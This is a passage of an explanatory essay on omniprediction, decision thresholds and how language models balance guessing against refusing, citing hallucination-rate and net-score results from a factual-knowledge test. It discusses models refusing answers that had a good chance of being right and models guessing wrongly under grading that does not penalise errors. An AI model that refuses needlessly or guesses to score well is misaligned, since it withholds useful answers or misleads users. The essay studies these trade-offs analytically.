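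A doctor who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad could set both costs at 0.5. With the same model, this doctor would treat nobody, at an average cost of 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, which is outside the tolerance. The same tolerance therefore rules out a model that can't tell patients apart for this doctor but not for the other. Someone has to decide how to compare the two doctors' stakes, or set a tolerance small enough for both.

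Averages can also hide harm to small groups. If the predictor's loss is 0.1 higher than the benchmark's for one patient in ten and the same for everyone else, the average difference is only 0.01. Expanding the benchmark class to include models that are accurate for the smaller group doesn't fully solve this, because the guarantee is still about average loss over all patients.

The developer also decides which outcome to predict, and users can apply their own values only to outcomes that the forecast distinguishes. For example, a forecast of whether a patient has pneumonia may not help a doctor whose decision depends on how severe the pneumonia is.

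### From token probabilities to answers

A language model's token probabilities describe what people write, so a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together can't compare the probability of "yes" with how sure they need to be before taking them. Adjusting that probability wouldn't help unless someone had checked it against correct answers about drugs.

Omniprediction is also harder when there are many possible outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method for k outcomes that needs about (1/ε)^(k+1) examples. With a tolerance ε of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for three outcomes and 100 billion for ten. The method would be infeasible for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues explain that methods of this type cannot avoid exponential growth, though a different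 approach might.

Gibbs and Tibshirani suggest a more practical forecast, the probability that a model's output contains an error. There are only two outcomes to predict, and users could compare the probability with their own thresholds to decide whether to rely on the answer or check it. To train such a predictor, a developer would need many answers that people or software had marked as right or wrong. The developer would also have to decide whether a misleading omission or a date that is off by one day counts as an error.

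Most chatbot users see only an answer or a refusal. Further training can teach the model to refuse when it is unsure, but the developer then sets much of the trade-off between wrong answers and refusals for everyone. In the pneumonia example, each doctor can apply a different threshold to the same 3%, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal can't recover the withheld answer, even if it had a 70% chance of being right.

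### How often models guess

The balance between guessing and refusing varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

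The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or refuses, so a model with a lower rate can still be wrong more often when it answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 100%, and 10% of its answers are wrong. Another that answers 30 correctly and 14 wrongly, and refuses the other 56, has a rate of 20%, but about 32% of its answers are wrong.

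Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones, so the two have equal weight. This suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A user who would be harmed more by a wrong answer might rank the models differently. Suppose one model gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong, another gets 50 right and 5 wrong, and both refuse the rest. Their net scores are 46 and 45. If each wrong answer subtracts three points instead of one, the scores become 2 and 35.

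Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025 and argued, like Kalai and colleagues, that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to answer difficult questions incorrectly than correctly.

These figures can't show that cross-entropy pretraining causes the remaining guesses. The models differ in their training data, their size and what their developers did after pretraining, and the published rates come from different effort settings. The rate also leaves out questions that a model answered correctly, so each model's rate is based on a different set of questions, and the more knowledgeable models are left with harder ones.

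If OpenAI used the same pretraining loss for both of its models, something else must explain the fall from 92% to 51%, and later training is an obvious candidate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (April 2026) reported on a related test of whether models object to questions that make no sense. GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them, and a version that uses more computation objected to only about 35%. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who published the results, speculated that the differences between models come from the middle and later stages of training, at least for models above a certain size.

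To measure the effect of the pretraining loss, a developer would have to pretrain two models that differed only in that loss, give them identical later training, and compare them under several penalties for wrong answers. If later training removed the gap between them, the developer could reasonably wait until then to decide when a model should guess. If the gap remained, the pretraining loss would have affected users in a way that this later training didn't correct.
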